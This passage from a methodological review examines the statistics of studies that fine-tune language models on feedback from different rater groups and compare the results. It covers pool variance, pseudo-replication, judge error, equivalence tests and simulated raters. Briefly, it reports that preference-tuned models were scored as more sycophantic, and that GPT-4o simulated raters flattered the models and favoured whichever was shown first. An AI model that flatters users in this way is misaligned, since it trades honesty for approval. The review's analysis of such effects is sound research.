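| Liberal minus conservative | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| White minus Black | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| Women minus men | −0.035 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

The omitted standard deviation is for the difference between two groups. For a single group, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 0.010 to 0.013. The ethnicity result would no longer be significant if using a different sample of 138 Black raters typically changed the models' emotional awareness by 1.3 percentage points, and using a different sample of white raters did the same. The minimum detectable effects in the table ignore pool variance, so the true minimums are larger. Even ignoring pool variance, the effect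 for politics is smaller than the design could reliably detect.

The human ratings allow a crude guess at the pool variance. The standard errors of the three rating differences were 30% to 39% of the differences. If the models' behaviour differs in proportion to the groups' preferences, and the participants' ratings measured those preferences with the same relative precision, rater sampling would add a standard deviation of about 0.019 for politics, 0.014 for ethnicity and 0.011 for gender. The difference for politics would then lose significance, while the p-values for ethnicity and gender would rise to about 0.02 and 0.03. The guessed variance is probably too low, because the training used pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the smallest groups had few such pairs.

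The meta-analysis also uses a test based on the normal distribution, which tends to make p-values too small with only seven architectures. A t-test with six degrees of freedom would give p-values of roughly 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, even with no pool variance. However, the team's formula for comparing two training conditions adds their variances as if they were independent. Both conditions use the same architectures and the same baseline models without fine-tuning, so some of the errors cancel in the comparison. If the team used this formula for the rater groups, it may have inflated the standard errors and therefore the p-values.

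Agreement between seven architectures makes it unlikely that a difference comes from a quirk of one model or a single bad training run. The architectures are not entirely independent, since three are versions of Llama 3 and two belong to the Wizard-Vicuna family. If the intervals and the results for each architecture confirm the differences, they would be good evidence that these particular datasets lead to different models. Extending the claim to liberals or Black people in general requires more pools of raters.

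### Noise in general-knowledge scores

The team also gave every model 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Feedback about toxicity or emotional awareness should barely affect these scores, so differences in them give some idea of how much the models varied for unrelated reasons.

Qwen3-14B, the largest model, answered 56.9% of questions correctly before fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned versions scored from 5.5 points below that to 4.5 points above, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and less when all versions answer the same questions. But the 2.7 points overstate the random variation between runs, because the training sets also differed in size and quality. The lowest-scoring version was trained only on responses on which all raters agreed.

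Comparing the two models in each demographic pair avoids much of this problem, since their training sets had equal numbers of ratings. The difference in MMLU score between the liberal and conservative models ranged from −2.7 to +2.8 points across the seven architectures. The standard deviation of the difference was 2.0 points for the political pair, 1.7 for the ethnic pair and 1.0 for the gender pair. Combining these gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for a single model's score, which is at the upper end of what *MAPES* found for most benchmarks after DPO.

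Averaging a difference over seven architectures reduces this noise to about 0.6 points. If toxicity and emotional awareness vary as little as MMLU scores do, variation between runs is too small to explain differences of 3.5 to 4.9 points. These two measures might vary more, however, because the feedback changes them directly. Two of the seven models also scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options, so their scores are weak evidence of how much training changed them.

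### Errors from the automated judge

Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time on average. With a sample this small, the true rate could be between about 73% and 92%. The team does not say what counts as agreement on toxicity scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. It also does not compare the 85% with the agreement expected by chance.

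If GPT-4o-mini misclassifies responses at the same rates for both groups' models, the measured difference between the models will be smaller than the true one. For example, if it recognises 85% of emotionally aware responses and correctly rejects 85% of the others, the measured difference will be 70% of the true difference ($0.85+0.85-1=0.70$), so a true difference of 7 points would be measured as 4.9.

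GPT-4o-mini can create a false difference between the groups' scores if it makes more errors on one group's models. Suppose that half of the responses from each group's models are emotionally aware, but GPT-4o-mini recognises 85% of these from one group's models and 75% from the other's, perhaps because the wording differs. If its errors on the remaining responses are equal, the scores would differ by 5 points although the models were equally good. The same error would recur in every architecture that learned that style of wording, so the meta-analysis would not detect it. The experts' check is too small to rule this out, because it covered 50 responses and the team had more than 100 fine-tuned models.

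The precision of the scores also depends on the number of test prompts, which the team does not report. All the models apparently answered the same prompts, so averaging the scores across architectures does not remove differences specific to those prompts.

### How combining ratings changes the training effect

The study also varied how to handle disagreement between raters, using all participants' toxicity ratings. This table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning:

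| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. Noise reduction is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that disagreement between raters contains useful information. Averaging removes the disagreement and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the team broke ties at random. Majority voting then amounts to picking one person's rating, and the two methods did give similar results. An average uses everyone's rating. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so the unanimous set was small,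 which is probably why it did worst.

The effect of training therefore depends strongly on how many ratings each response has. Most responses had no rating from a Black participant and very few had several, so averaging could not have reduced the noise in that group's ratings much.

The training method matters even more for how much of the difference between rater groups reaches the trained model. Training on both qualities at once reduced toxicity by 0.159 with DPO but by only 0.020 with GRPO. If the difference between models trained on women's and men's feedback shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.004 under GRPO, far too small for this design to detect.

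### Estimating pool variance from the same ratings

The existing ratings include enough white participants to estimate pool variance for that group. The 748 white participants could form five separate pools of 138, which is the number of Black participants. Training all seven architectures on each pool would take 35 runs. After averaging over architectures, the standard deviation between the five pools would reflect both how much the models' emotional awareness depends on which white raters took part and the remaining noise from training.

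The models trained on Black raters' feedback could then be compared with all five white pools. If the variance between pools is the same in both groups, these models' average score would have to be about 3.0 standard deviations from the white pools' average to differ significantly at the 5% level. The reported difference of 0.046 would therefore be significant only if the standard deviation between pools were below about 0.015.

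## Models trained on one country's feedback, and what a null result rules out

Ali and colleagues had to form most of their training pairs from different people's ratings. The PRISM dataset avoids this problem because its participants rated several responses to the same prompt. A student project used PRISM to train four models, each on feedback from a different country, and found no sign that this moved the models towards their raters' national opinions. With only one model per country, it is hard to tell how large an effect this null result rules out.

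### The PRISM dataset

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings. The samples from the United States and the United Kingdom match each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender.

The team asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two alternative responses at every turn.

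Leniency therefore cancels out in PRISM comparisons. But participants wrote their own prompts, so people from two countries rarely judged the same responses. A difference between models trained on their feedback could come from what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues found that people's backgrounds somewhat influenced their choice of topic, and acknowledge that letting participants write their own prompts "complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power".

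PRISM also shows how much preferences depend on which people take part. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the 21 models by their ratings, about ten models came first roughly equally often. Differences between regions are therefore hard to interpret. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, but a small sample could produce such a change by chance.

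### Four countries, four models

Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. Each copy was trained on about 600 pairs of responses rated by people in one country, either the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They used only pairs from open-topic conversations, to test whether neutral feedback can pass on opinions about unrelated matters.

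The project has not been peer reviewed. Its write-ups include *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback* and *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, both posted to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The site automatically rejected them under its rule against text that relies heavily on a language model. The rule concerns the writing, so the rejection is not evidence about whether the experiment was sound. The write-ups link to a repository with the code and trained models, and one of them describes the work as "purely preliminary and exploratory".

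The inspiration was an Anthropic experiment in which one language model passed a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another through lists of numbers. The transfer failed when the two models had different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model. Human raters share no base model with Qwen, so there was little reason to expect the same mechanism to work. Ordinary learning from raters' choices could still have an effect.

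The training data were probably noisy. Each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-rated responses, as long as their scores differed by at least two points on a 100-point slider. That minimum is very small, and Kirk and colleagues treated gaps of up to five points as ties when they ranked models.

The write-ups do not give the number of raters per country. Each person had two neutral conversations, and PRISM conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so one pair per turn gives about seven pairs per person. At that rate, 600 pairs would take almost 90 raters. The American and British samples were large enough, with about 300 people each. The remaining 900 or so participants came from dozens of countries, so the Chilean and Mexican pools may have been much smaller. The students note that these two countries had less data, although they also describe the datasets as balanced.

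### Hundreds of questions but one model per country

The students tested the models on GlobalOpinionsQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in a country who chose it. The similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so identical distributions score 1.

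The UK model matched Chilean opinions better than the Chile model did. The difference was only 0.0024, but its p-value was below 0.001. The test treated each question as an independent observation, and between 200 and 500 questions had Chilean data. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of $s$ from question to question, the standard error over $Q$ questions is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{Q}}.$$

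This shrinks towards zero as $Q$ grows, so with enough questions any two models that differ at all on average will differ significantly.

The p-value is evidence that these two models would also differ on other questions of the same kind. It provides no evidence about British and Chilean raters, because the study has only one model per country. Treating the questions as independent units when making a claim about countries is pseudo-replication, like treating 82 patients as independent units when comparing two hospitals.

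A little variation between models would make the difference of 0.0024 non-significant. A p-value of 0.001 implies a standard error of about 0.0007. Significance at the 5% level requires a total standard error below $0.0024/1.96=0.0012$, so the omitted variation can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.001 in the difference, or 0.0007 per model. Even if the questions added no noise, the limit would be 0.0009 per model. So if retraining with a new seed or new raters typically changed a model's score by 0.001, the difference would not be significant. Benchmark scores after DPO vary between seeds by 0.002 to 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, though similarity scores could be more stable.

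### A comparison that separates countries from models

The main test used each model's *own-country advantage*, which is its similarity to the country whose feedback it was trained on minus its average similarity to the other three countries.

| Model | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

All four confidence intervals included zero, and the students concluded that opinions did not transfer reliably. But this pattern would appear even if training had no effect, because all the models matched American and British opinions better (about 0.74) than Chilean and Mexican ones (0.70 to 0.72). If four identical models scored 0.74 for the United States, 0.74 for the United Kingdom, 0.70 for Chile and 0.72 for Mexico, their "advantages" would be +0.020, +0.020, −0.033 and −0.007.

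The four numbers become more informative when averaged. Write the similarity between model $m$ and country $c$ as

$$s_{mc}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_c+\gamma\,I_{mc}+e_{mc},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $\alpha_m$ is how well model $m$ does in general, $\beta_c$ is how easy country $c$ is to match, and $e_{mc}$ is noise. $I_{mc}$ is 1 if the model was trained on that country's feedback and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the effect of interest. Subtracting the other countries' scores removes $\alpha_m$ from each advantage. The differences between countries cancel in the average, because each country is the "own" country once and one of the "others" three times. What remains is an estimate of $\gamma$:

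$$\hat\gamma=\frac{0.022+0.021-0.033-0.016}{4}=-0.0015.$$

On average, the models matched their own countries very slightly *worse* than the others, once general differences between models and countries are removed.

This average also allows a test with the model as the unit. There are 24 ways to assign the four models to the four countries. If the raters' country made no difference, every assignment would be equally likely to give the highest total similarity. The correct assignment would need a higher total than all the others to reach a one-sided p-value of $1/24$, or 0.042. Since $\hat\gamma$ is negative, the correct assignment's total is slightly below the average of the 24. The test has little power with only four models, but it does not count questions as if they were countries.

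### Telling American outputs from British ones

The students also tested whether the models differed in style. They collected 290 responses to 30 neutral prompts, 150 from the US model and 140 from the UK model, and measured 22 features such as word count and punctuation. A classifier given these features correctly identified which model wrote a response 52.67% of the time. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* wrongly calls this result "technically significant".

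With 290 responses, the standard error of a 50% success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{290}}=0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. The result is 2.67 points above chance, which is less than one standard error (p = 0.36). Always guessing "US" would have been right 51.7% of the time. The students' own margin of ±9.57 points also includes 50%.

There may have been more than 290 responses, because no whole number of correct answers out of 290 gives 52.67%, while 316 out of 600 does. With 600 responses, the result would be 1.3 standard errors above chance (p = 0.19), which is still not significant.

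The same uncertainty affects the individual features. Three of the 22 differed significantly. The US model used more colons (a difference of 0.27 standard deviations) and a more varied vocabulary (0.17), and the UK model used more question marks (0.21). With 290 responses, only a difference of at least 0.23 would be significant, so only the difference in colons would qualify. With 600, all three would. Chance alone would produce about one significant feature in 22 on average, and three or more about 9% of the time if the features were independent.

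The students summarise the overall difference in style as a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.147. A divergence can't be negative, so chance variation pushes it above zero even when there is no real difference. They sorted each feature's values into 50 bins. If the values were spread evenly across the bins, two identical models would have an average divergence of about 0.14 with 145 responses each, or 0.06 with 300 each. Real values bunch together, which lowers these figures. Comparing two sets of responses from the same model would give the right baseline.

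These results don't rule out a real difference in style. If the classifier used 290 responses, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 47% to 58%. Even if colon use truly differed by 0.27 standard deviations, a classifier relying on that alone would be right only about 55% of the time, which falls within that interval.

### Training on a group's opinions or its writing

Two papers from 2026 also examine models adapted to particular groups. Neither used raters' preferences, so their results concern different treatments.

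| Models | What the group provided | Models trained per group |
|---|---|---|
| Four-country project | Ratings of chatbot responses | 1 |
| German and Mexican fine-tuning | Average answers to survey questions | 6, one for each base model |
| OpinionGPT | Text written on Reddit | 1 |

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, fine-tuned six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters on answers from the World Values Survey. One version of each model learned typical German answers and another learned typical Mexican ones. The team then asked the models four new questions, for instance about happiness and trust, each time describing a respondent of a certain age, sex, country and so on. A combined score measured whether the answers matched those of real people and whether they differed between groups in the right way.

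The team calculated this score separately for 30 subgroups, such as women or retired people. German fine-tuning improved the score in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons with the original models and worsened it in 49.7%. For Mexican fine-tuning, the figures were 40.8% and 48.5%. These comparisons are not independent, because they come from only six fine-tuned models, each tested on four questions in two ways for 30 subgroups. A sign test that treated them as independent would give p = 0.004 for German fine-tuning and p = 0.002 for Mexican. A general harmful effect is much less certain than these p-values suggest, since two of the six models improved on average with both German and Mexican training.

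Fine-tuning did not reliably bring the models' answers closer to the target country's either. When the models wrote out their answers, fine-tuning for Mexico moved the average answer 0.037 closer to the Mexican average on a scale from 0 to 1, but fine-tuning for Germany moved it 0.087 further from the German average. da Silva and colleagues repeated these tests three times with new random seeds, but the seeds affected only how the answers were generated. They trained each version once, so their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs.

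*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) evaluated OpinionGPT, a set of small add-ons to a language model. Each add-on was trained on Reddit forums where members of one group, such as Germans or conservatives, answer questions. This teaches a model how people write as well as what they think, whereas raters only choose between responses they didn't write.

For all ten groups tested, OpinionGPT's answers to 193 survey questions were closer to the group's real answers than the unmodified model's were. Training on any Reddit discussions might have had this effect, so the comparison does not show that the add-ons learned anything specific to their groups. A better test would compare how well the German add-on and the others match German opinions, as $\hat\gamma$ does for the four-country project.

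Williams and colleagues also tested whether answers to different questions were related in the same way as in the survey. For example, groups that value religion more may also place more weight on obedience. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups, then compared the pattern with that of real respondents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpinionGPT scored 0.090 and the unmodified model, when told to answer as a member of the group, scored 0.158. The interval for OpinionGPT, 0.08 to 0.10, is narrow because it reflects only the randomness in 500 generated answers per question. Retraining the add-ons could change the result by much more.

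### Reporting what a null result excludes

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is negligible or that the study was too imprecise to find it. The confidence interval helps distinguish these cases. In the four-country project, the US model's advantage was 0.022, with an interval that included zero. If the interval is symmetrical, it must reach at least 0.044, so it does not rule out an advantage almost as large as the whole range of similarity scores, from 0.70 to 0.75.

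The average effect of −0.0015 could be more informative, but it needs a standard error. A researcher could estimate $\sigma_e$, the standard deviation of the noise term $e_{mc}$, from the project's heat map, which contains all 16 combinations of model and country. The standard error of $\hat\gamma$ is roughly $\sigma_e/\sqrt3$. If $\sigma_e$ were 0.003, for example, the 90% interval would run from −0.005 to +0.002. That would rule out all but a very small own-country effect for models trained this way, although four countries are a narrow basis for a general claim.

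Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to conclude that an effect is negligible. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. They test whether the true difference is above the lower limit and below the upper limit, each at the 5% level. Both tests are significant if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The next table shows hypothetical differences in refusal rates with a margin of ±3 percentage points.

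| Difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Negligible |
| 1 point | −4 to 6 | No | Inconclusive |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Real but negligible |
| 5 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | Yes | Large enough to matter |

da Silva and colleagues used this method to check whether they could reproduce an earlier study's results with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They measured how far the model's answers were from people's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and set a margin of ±0.005, a tenth of the narrowest quality band in the original study. When they read the answers from the model's probabilities, the old and new results were equivalent on all four questions. When the model wrote out its answers, two questions showed significant differences and the other two were inconclusive. The team resampled whole blocks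 of data from one country and survey wave, which avoids treating related groups of respondents as independent.

Showing that an effect is smaller than a given margin takes about as much data as detecting an effect of that size. If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test has 80% power when the margin is about 2.9 standard errors, while the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. The earlier hypothetical design with ten rater pools per group could therefore establish equivalence only within a margin of a little over 5.5 percentage points.

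An equivalence test of rater groups also has to allow for pool variance and run variance. With only one pool per group, two models may behave alike because the raters in each pool happened to offset a real difference between the groups.

Researchers also need to check that training worked. In the four-country project, 600 pairs in batches of 16 over three passes give only about 110 updates, and the write-ups report no test of whether the models learned their raters' choices. Researchers could test this by holding back some pairs from each country. If the Chile model predicted new Chilean choices no better than the original Qwen model did, the lack of any effect on opinions would be little evidence about whether learned preferences can spread to unrelated subjects.

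## A trial of personalised and pooled training with 530 returning raters

The four-country project tested its models on survey questions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead brought back 530 participants from 52 countries, about two years after they gave the feedback in the PRISM dataset, to judge models trained on that feedback. The experiment compares training on everyone's feedback with training that adapts to each person, so it does not compare groups. But it illustrates how precisely people can measure the difference between two models, and what such a measurement misses.

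### Four models, one set of judges

Each participant judged four models without knowing which was which:

- The **generic model** was Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it.
- The **pooled model** was the same model after DPO on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- The **personalised model** learned from the same preferences but also received a code identifying the rater.
- The **prompted model** had no extra training. Its instructions described the participant's demographics, in some versions with a summary of their past preferences.

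The personal code consists of ten learned vectors placed in front of the prompt. These vectors are a weighted mixture of ten components that all raters share, so only the ten weights are specific to each rater. Half of the training objective used the rater's own code, and the other half used a generic code.

Participants held four rounds of conversations, one each about anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening prompt, saw a reply from each of four models and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. This produced 8,473 conversations and 67,821 judgments.

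### Why judging every model raises power

When the same people rate two models, their leniency cancels, just as it does when one person compares two responses.

Let $s^2$ be the variance of people's average ratings of one model, and $r$ the correlation between a person's average ratings of two models. With $R$ people who each rate both models, the difference between the models' averages has the variance

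$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{R}.$$

With separate groups of $R$ people for each model, $r$ is zero and the variance is $2s^2/R$.

In the PRISM-X rating analysis, the variance between people was 144, and the remaining variance of a single rating was 476. Each person rated each model four times, so $s^2=144+476/4=263$ and $r=144/263=0.55$. With 530 people, the standard error is 0.67 points, almost exactly the 0.676 that Kirk and colleagues report. Separate groups would need about 1,170 people per model, or 2,340 in total, to reach the same standard error.

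Each participant saw only one of the prompted model's four versions, so the versions can be compared between groups of participants. The difference between prompts with and without the preference summary has a standard error of about 1.4 points, twice as large, although it comes from the same 530 people.

Some raters may consistently prefer one of the models, and unlike differences in leniency, these preferences do not cancel. The rating analysis has no term for them, so its standard error could be too small. But it also does not account for all four models having answered the same opening prompt, and this omission could make the standard error too large.

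A study of rater groups could use the same method by having every judge evaluate both groups' models. This would reduce evaluation error but not pool variance, because each rater who supplied training data still belongs to only one group.

### What personalisation added

Tuning on human preferences clearly made the model more popular. In the table, the column on first replies excludes rounds with technical failures, and the ratings are adjusted for those failures.

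| Model | Chosen as favourite first reply | Rating compared with the generic model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | 4.47 to 7.10 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | 3.00 to 5.65 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −4.93 to −2.30 |

Pooled feedback therefore accounts for about three quarters of the personalised model's advantage. The difference between the two tuned models is much smaller, and Kirk and colleagues call the gain from personalisation marginal. The next table gives this difference and the minimum detectable effect, calculated as 2.8 standard errors, for four measures. For choices, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

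| Personalised compared with pooled | Difference | 95% interval | p | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (0 to 100) | +1.46 | 0.13 to 2.78 | 0.031 | 1.9 |
| Weekly price | +$0.10 | $0.00 to $0.19 | 0.043 | $0.13 |
| Favourite first reply (odds ratio) | 1.12 | 1.00 to 1.25 | 0.045 | 1.17 |
| Ranked first after the conversation (odds ratio) | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.19 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

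All four estimates are smaller than the design could reliably detect. If the true difference in ratings were one point, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. The measures also come from the same people and conversations, so they are not independent evidence. After the team's correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in ratings remains significant.

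Even that result depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message instead of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these failures than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues tried six ways of handling the problem and concluded that their main findings were robust. This is true of the advantage of tuned models over the generic one, but subtracting the two tuned models' results gives a less stable picture:

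| Treatment of failures | Personalised minus pooled |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 points |
| One adjustment for any failure | 2.9 points |
| Separate adjustments for first-turn and later failures (main analysis) | 1.5 points |
| Failed conversations removed | 0.9 points |
| Every round with a failure removed | 0.7 points |
| Every person who had a failure removed | 0.4 points |

The standard errors in the last three rows are about 0.7 to 0.8 points, so none of these differences is significant. The adjustments in the main analysis assume that a failure lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which may not be true. Removing conversations can also cause bias, because longer conversations have more chances to fail. The result for the choice of first reply varies less, with an odds ratio between 1.11 and 1.24 under all six treatments.

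It is also unclear whether personal data caused the difference. The personalised model had a different training objective and ten extra vectors in front of each prompt, and these might have helped even if the codes contained nothing useful about individuals. A better comparison would have participants judge the personalised model once with their own code and once with a stranger's. Both versions would use the same trained network and differ only in the personal information.

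### Many judgments of one training run

The paper lists one training configuration for the two tuned models and reports no repeated runs or seeds, so each model was apparently trained once. The standard error of 0.676 covers variation between participants and conversations but not between training runs.

By the same calculation as for Ali and colleagues' results, the personalised model's advantage would no longer be significant if retraining typically changed a model's average rating by more than about 0.22 points on the 100-point scale. PRISM-X does not estimate how much retraining changes ratings.

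The advantage over the generic model is much more robust. It would remain significant unless retraining changed the average rating by more than about 2.1 points for the pooled model or 2.9 points for the personalised one.

Recruiting more participants cannot solve this problem. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the minimum detectable effect with one run of each model is about 2.7 points with 530 participants and still 2.0 with an unlimited number. A cheaper solution is to train five copies of each model and randomly assign every participant one copy of each. With the same 530 people, this would lower the minimum detectable effect for the training method as a whole to about 2.1 points.

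### Longer replies

Every model had instructions to answer in about 50 words, but the tuned models wrote longer replies than the two untuned ones. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. That is 71 characters more than the untuned models' average.

Participants liked longer replies. Each additional 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite first reply. At that rate, 49 characters multiply the odds by about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage of 1.31. Kirk and colleagues repeated their analyses with length as an additional variable:

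| Compared with the generic model | Personalised | Adjusted for length | Pooled | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first reply (odds ratio) | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Ranked first (odds ratio) | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |

Training made the replies longer, so length is one way training affected people's choices. The unadjusted figures measure how much more people liked the tuned models, including any effect of length, while the adjusted figures estimate how much more they would have liked them if the replies had been equally long. The adjustment is more reliable for first replies than for whole conversations, because people may talk longer with a model they already like, which produces more text.

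Length does not explain why participants chose the personalised model's first reply more often than the pooled model's. The two models' first replies were about the same length, and the length-adjusted odds ratios, 1.14 for the personalised model and 1.02 for the pooled model, still differ by a factor of 1.12. Adjusting for length does reduce the difference in ratings between the two models, from 1.5 to 0.7 points.

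In a study of rater groups, a difference in length could easily look like a difference in values. Imagine two groups that want the same things from a chatbot. One group happens to supply cleaner data, so training changes its model more, and the model writes replies of 355 characters while the other group's model writes 306. Now suppose that every 100 characters of text have a 20% chance of containing a phrase that acknowledges the user's feelings. The share of replies with at least one such phrase would be

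$$1-0.8^{3.55}\approx55\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad1-0.8^{3.06}\approx49\%.$$

An automated judge that looks for these phrases would rate the first model about 5 percentage points more emotionally aware. In this example, the groups' values don't cause the difference, but it is as large as the one Ali and colleagues found between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' feedback.

Other side effects could mislead researchers in the same way. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, gave the tuned models higher scores than the untuned ones for sycophancy (by 0.50 points), acting like a friend (0.63) and giving specific, detailed answers (0.46). Participants rated conversations with more of these traits higher, even at equal length. If one group's data simply trained its model more effectively, that model would probably have more of all three traits.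 Researchers who find that one group's model is more agreeable should therefore check whether it has also moved further from the starting model overall.

### From individuals to groups

The small gain from personalisation might seem to imply that group differences are even smaller. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a rater's individual identity predicts ratings much better than demographics do, so if adapting a model to each person barely makes people like it more, adapting it to their group should help even less.

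This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the personalised model learned what each individual wants. PRISM participants each rated responses on only about 18 conversation turns, and their preferences may have changed in two years, although 92% agreed that their old description of how an AI should behave still fitted. A group of several hundred people provides far more data, so a model could learn the group's average preference more accurately than any one member's.

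Kirk and colleagues note another limitation, which is that people with different preferences often ask about different things. The pooled model may therefore have already learned which answers suit the people who ask each kind of question. If so, personal codes would add little. Two groups could still want different answers to the *same* prompt, which is what a study of rater groups would test.

A more basic problem is that a large change in a model's behaviour can have a small effect on how much people like it. Suppose a person's rating of a model falls by 1 point if its refusal rate is 10 percentage points away from the rate they prefer, and by 4 points if it is 20 away. One group wants the model to refuse 10% of a set of borderline requests, and the other wants it to refuse 30%. If a pooled model refuses 20%, each group rates it 1 point lower than a model with their preferred rate. Giving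 each group its own model would therefore raise ratings by only 1 point, less than the 1.9 points that PRISM-X could reliably detect, even though the two models' refusal rates would differ by 20 percentage points.

Conversely, personalisation could please many individuals by making answers longer for some and shorter for others, without changing the average length in any demographic group.

PRISM-X therefore suggests that group effects on satisfaction are small, at least for this model and this amount of feedback. It provides little evidence about group effects on refusals, toxicity or political opinions.

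### Simulated raters

Human judges are expensive, so researchers often use language models in their place. Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played each participant, using instructions that contained the person's demographics, values and written preferences. In one version, the simulated raters read the real participants' conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, they held their own conversations before ranking the models.

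The simulation's estimates of the four models' overall popularity had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those from real people, but a correlation across four models can easily be high when two of them are clearly better than the others. Real people slightly preferred the personalised model to the pooled one, a small difference that is the hardest to measure. The simulated raters who read the real conversations preferred the pooled model.

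They were also poor at predicting individuals:

| Source of the prediction | Correctly identified the model that a person ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated rater after its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated rater who read the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings from the same round | 69% |

The order of the models strongly influenced the simulated raters. After their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best 7% of the time. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring a particular model, but the bias still makes the rankings noisier.

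Simulated raters also tended to choose general policy debates such as universal basic income, while some topics, including abortion and immigration to the United Kingdom, came up almost only among real people. The simulated raters were much more flattering towards the models and more similar to each other, and the models gave them more opinionated and more sycophantic answers.

Adding simulated raters to a human sample therefore does not add power in the ordinary sense. If the simulation misjudges the difference between two models by $b$ points on average, the expected squared error of an estimate from $n$ simulated raters is

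$$b^2+\frac{v}{n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of one simulated rater's estimate. A larger $n$ reduces only the second term. With a bias of 1.5 points, about the size of the personalised model's advantage, an unlimited number of simulated raters would be no more accurate than roughly 100 real people using the PRISM-X design. All the simulated raters are also the same language model with different instructions, so counting them as independent people would be pseudo-replication.

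The bias could be worse for comparisons between groups. A simulated conservative reflects what GPT-4o has learned about conservatives, so a difference between simulated groups may be a stereotype. Using simulated raters to plan a study is also risky, because they resemble each other too closely. If the standard deviation between them is half that between real people, the sample size calculated from them could be as little as a quarter of what is needed.

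Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation as a relatively naive method, and newer ones may do better. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from a survey of 996 people in the United States, that simulated respondents suit exploratory research but should not replace measurement. Prolific, the company behind the study, sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

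## Why positive findings from small, noisy studies often exaggerate

PRISM-X had 530 judges but apparently only one training run per model. Other studies of models trained on human ratings have similar gaps. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the original PRISM data to test whether a representative set of raters produces a better model. They used a lottery to pick a panel of 145 PRISM participants that matched American adults on age, ethnicity, religion and four other characteristics. They then used DPO to train some Llama models on the panel's preferences and others on those of all 1,394 participants with usable data. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. At the largest model size, the panel's model beat the all-participant model in 62% of rankings.

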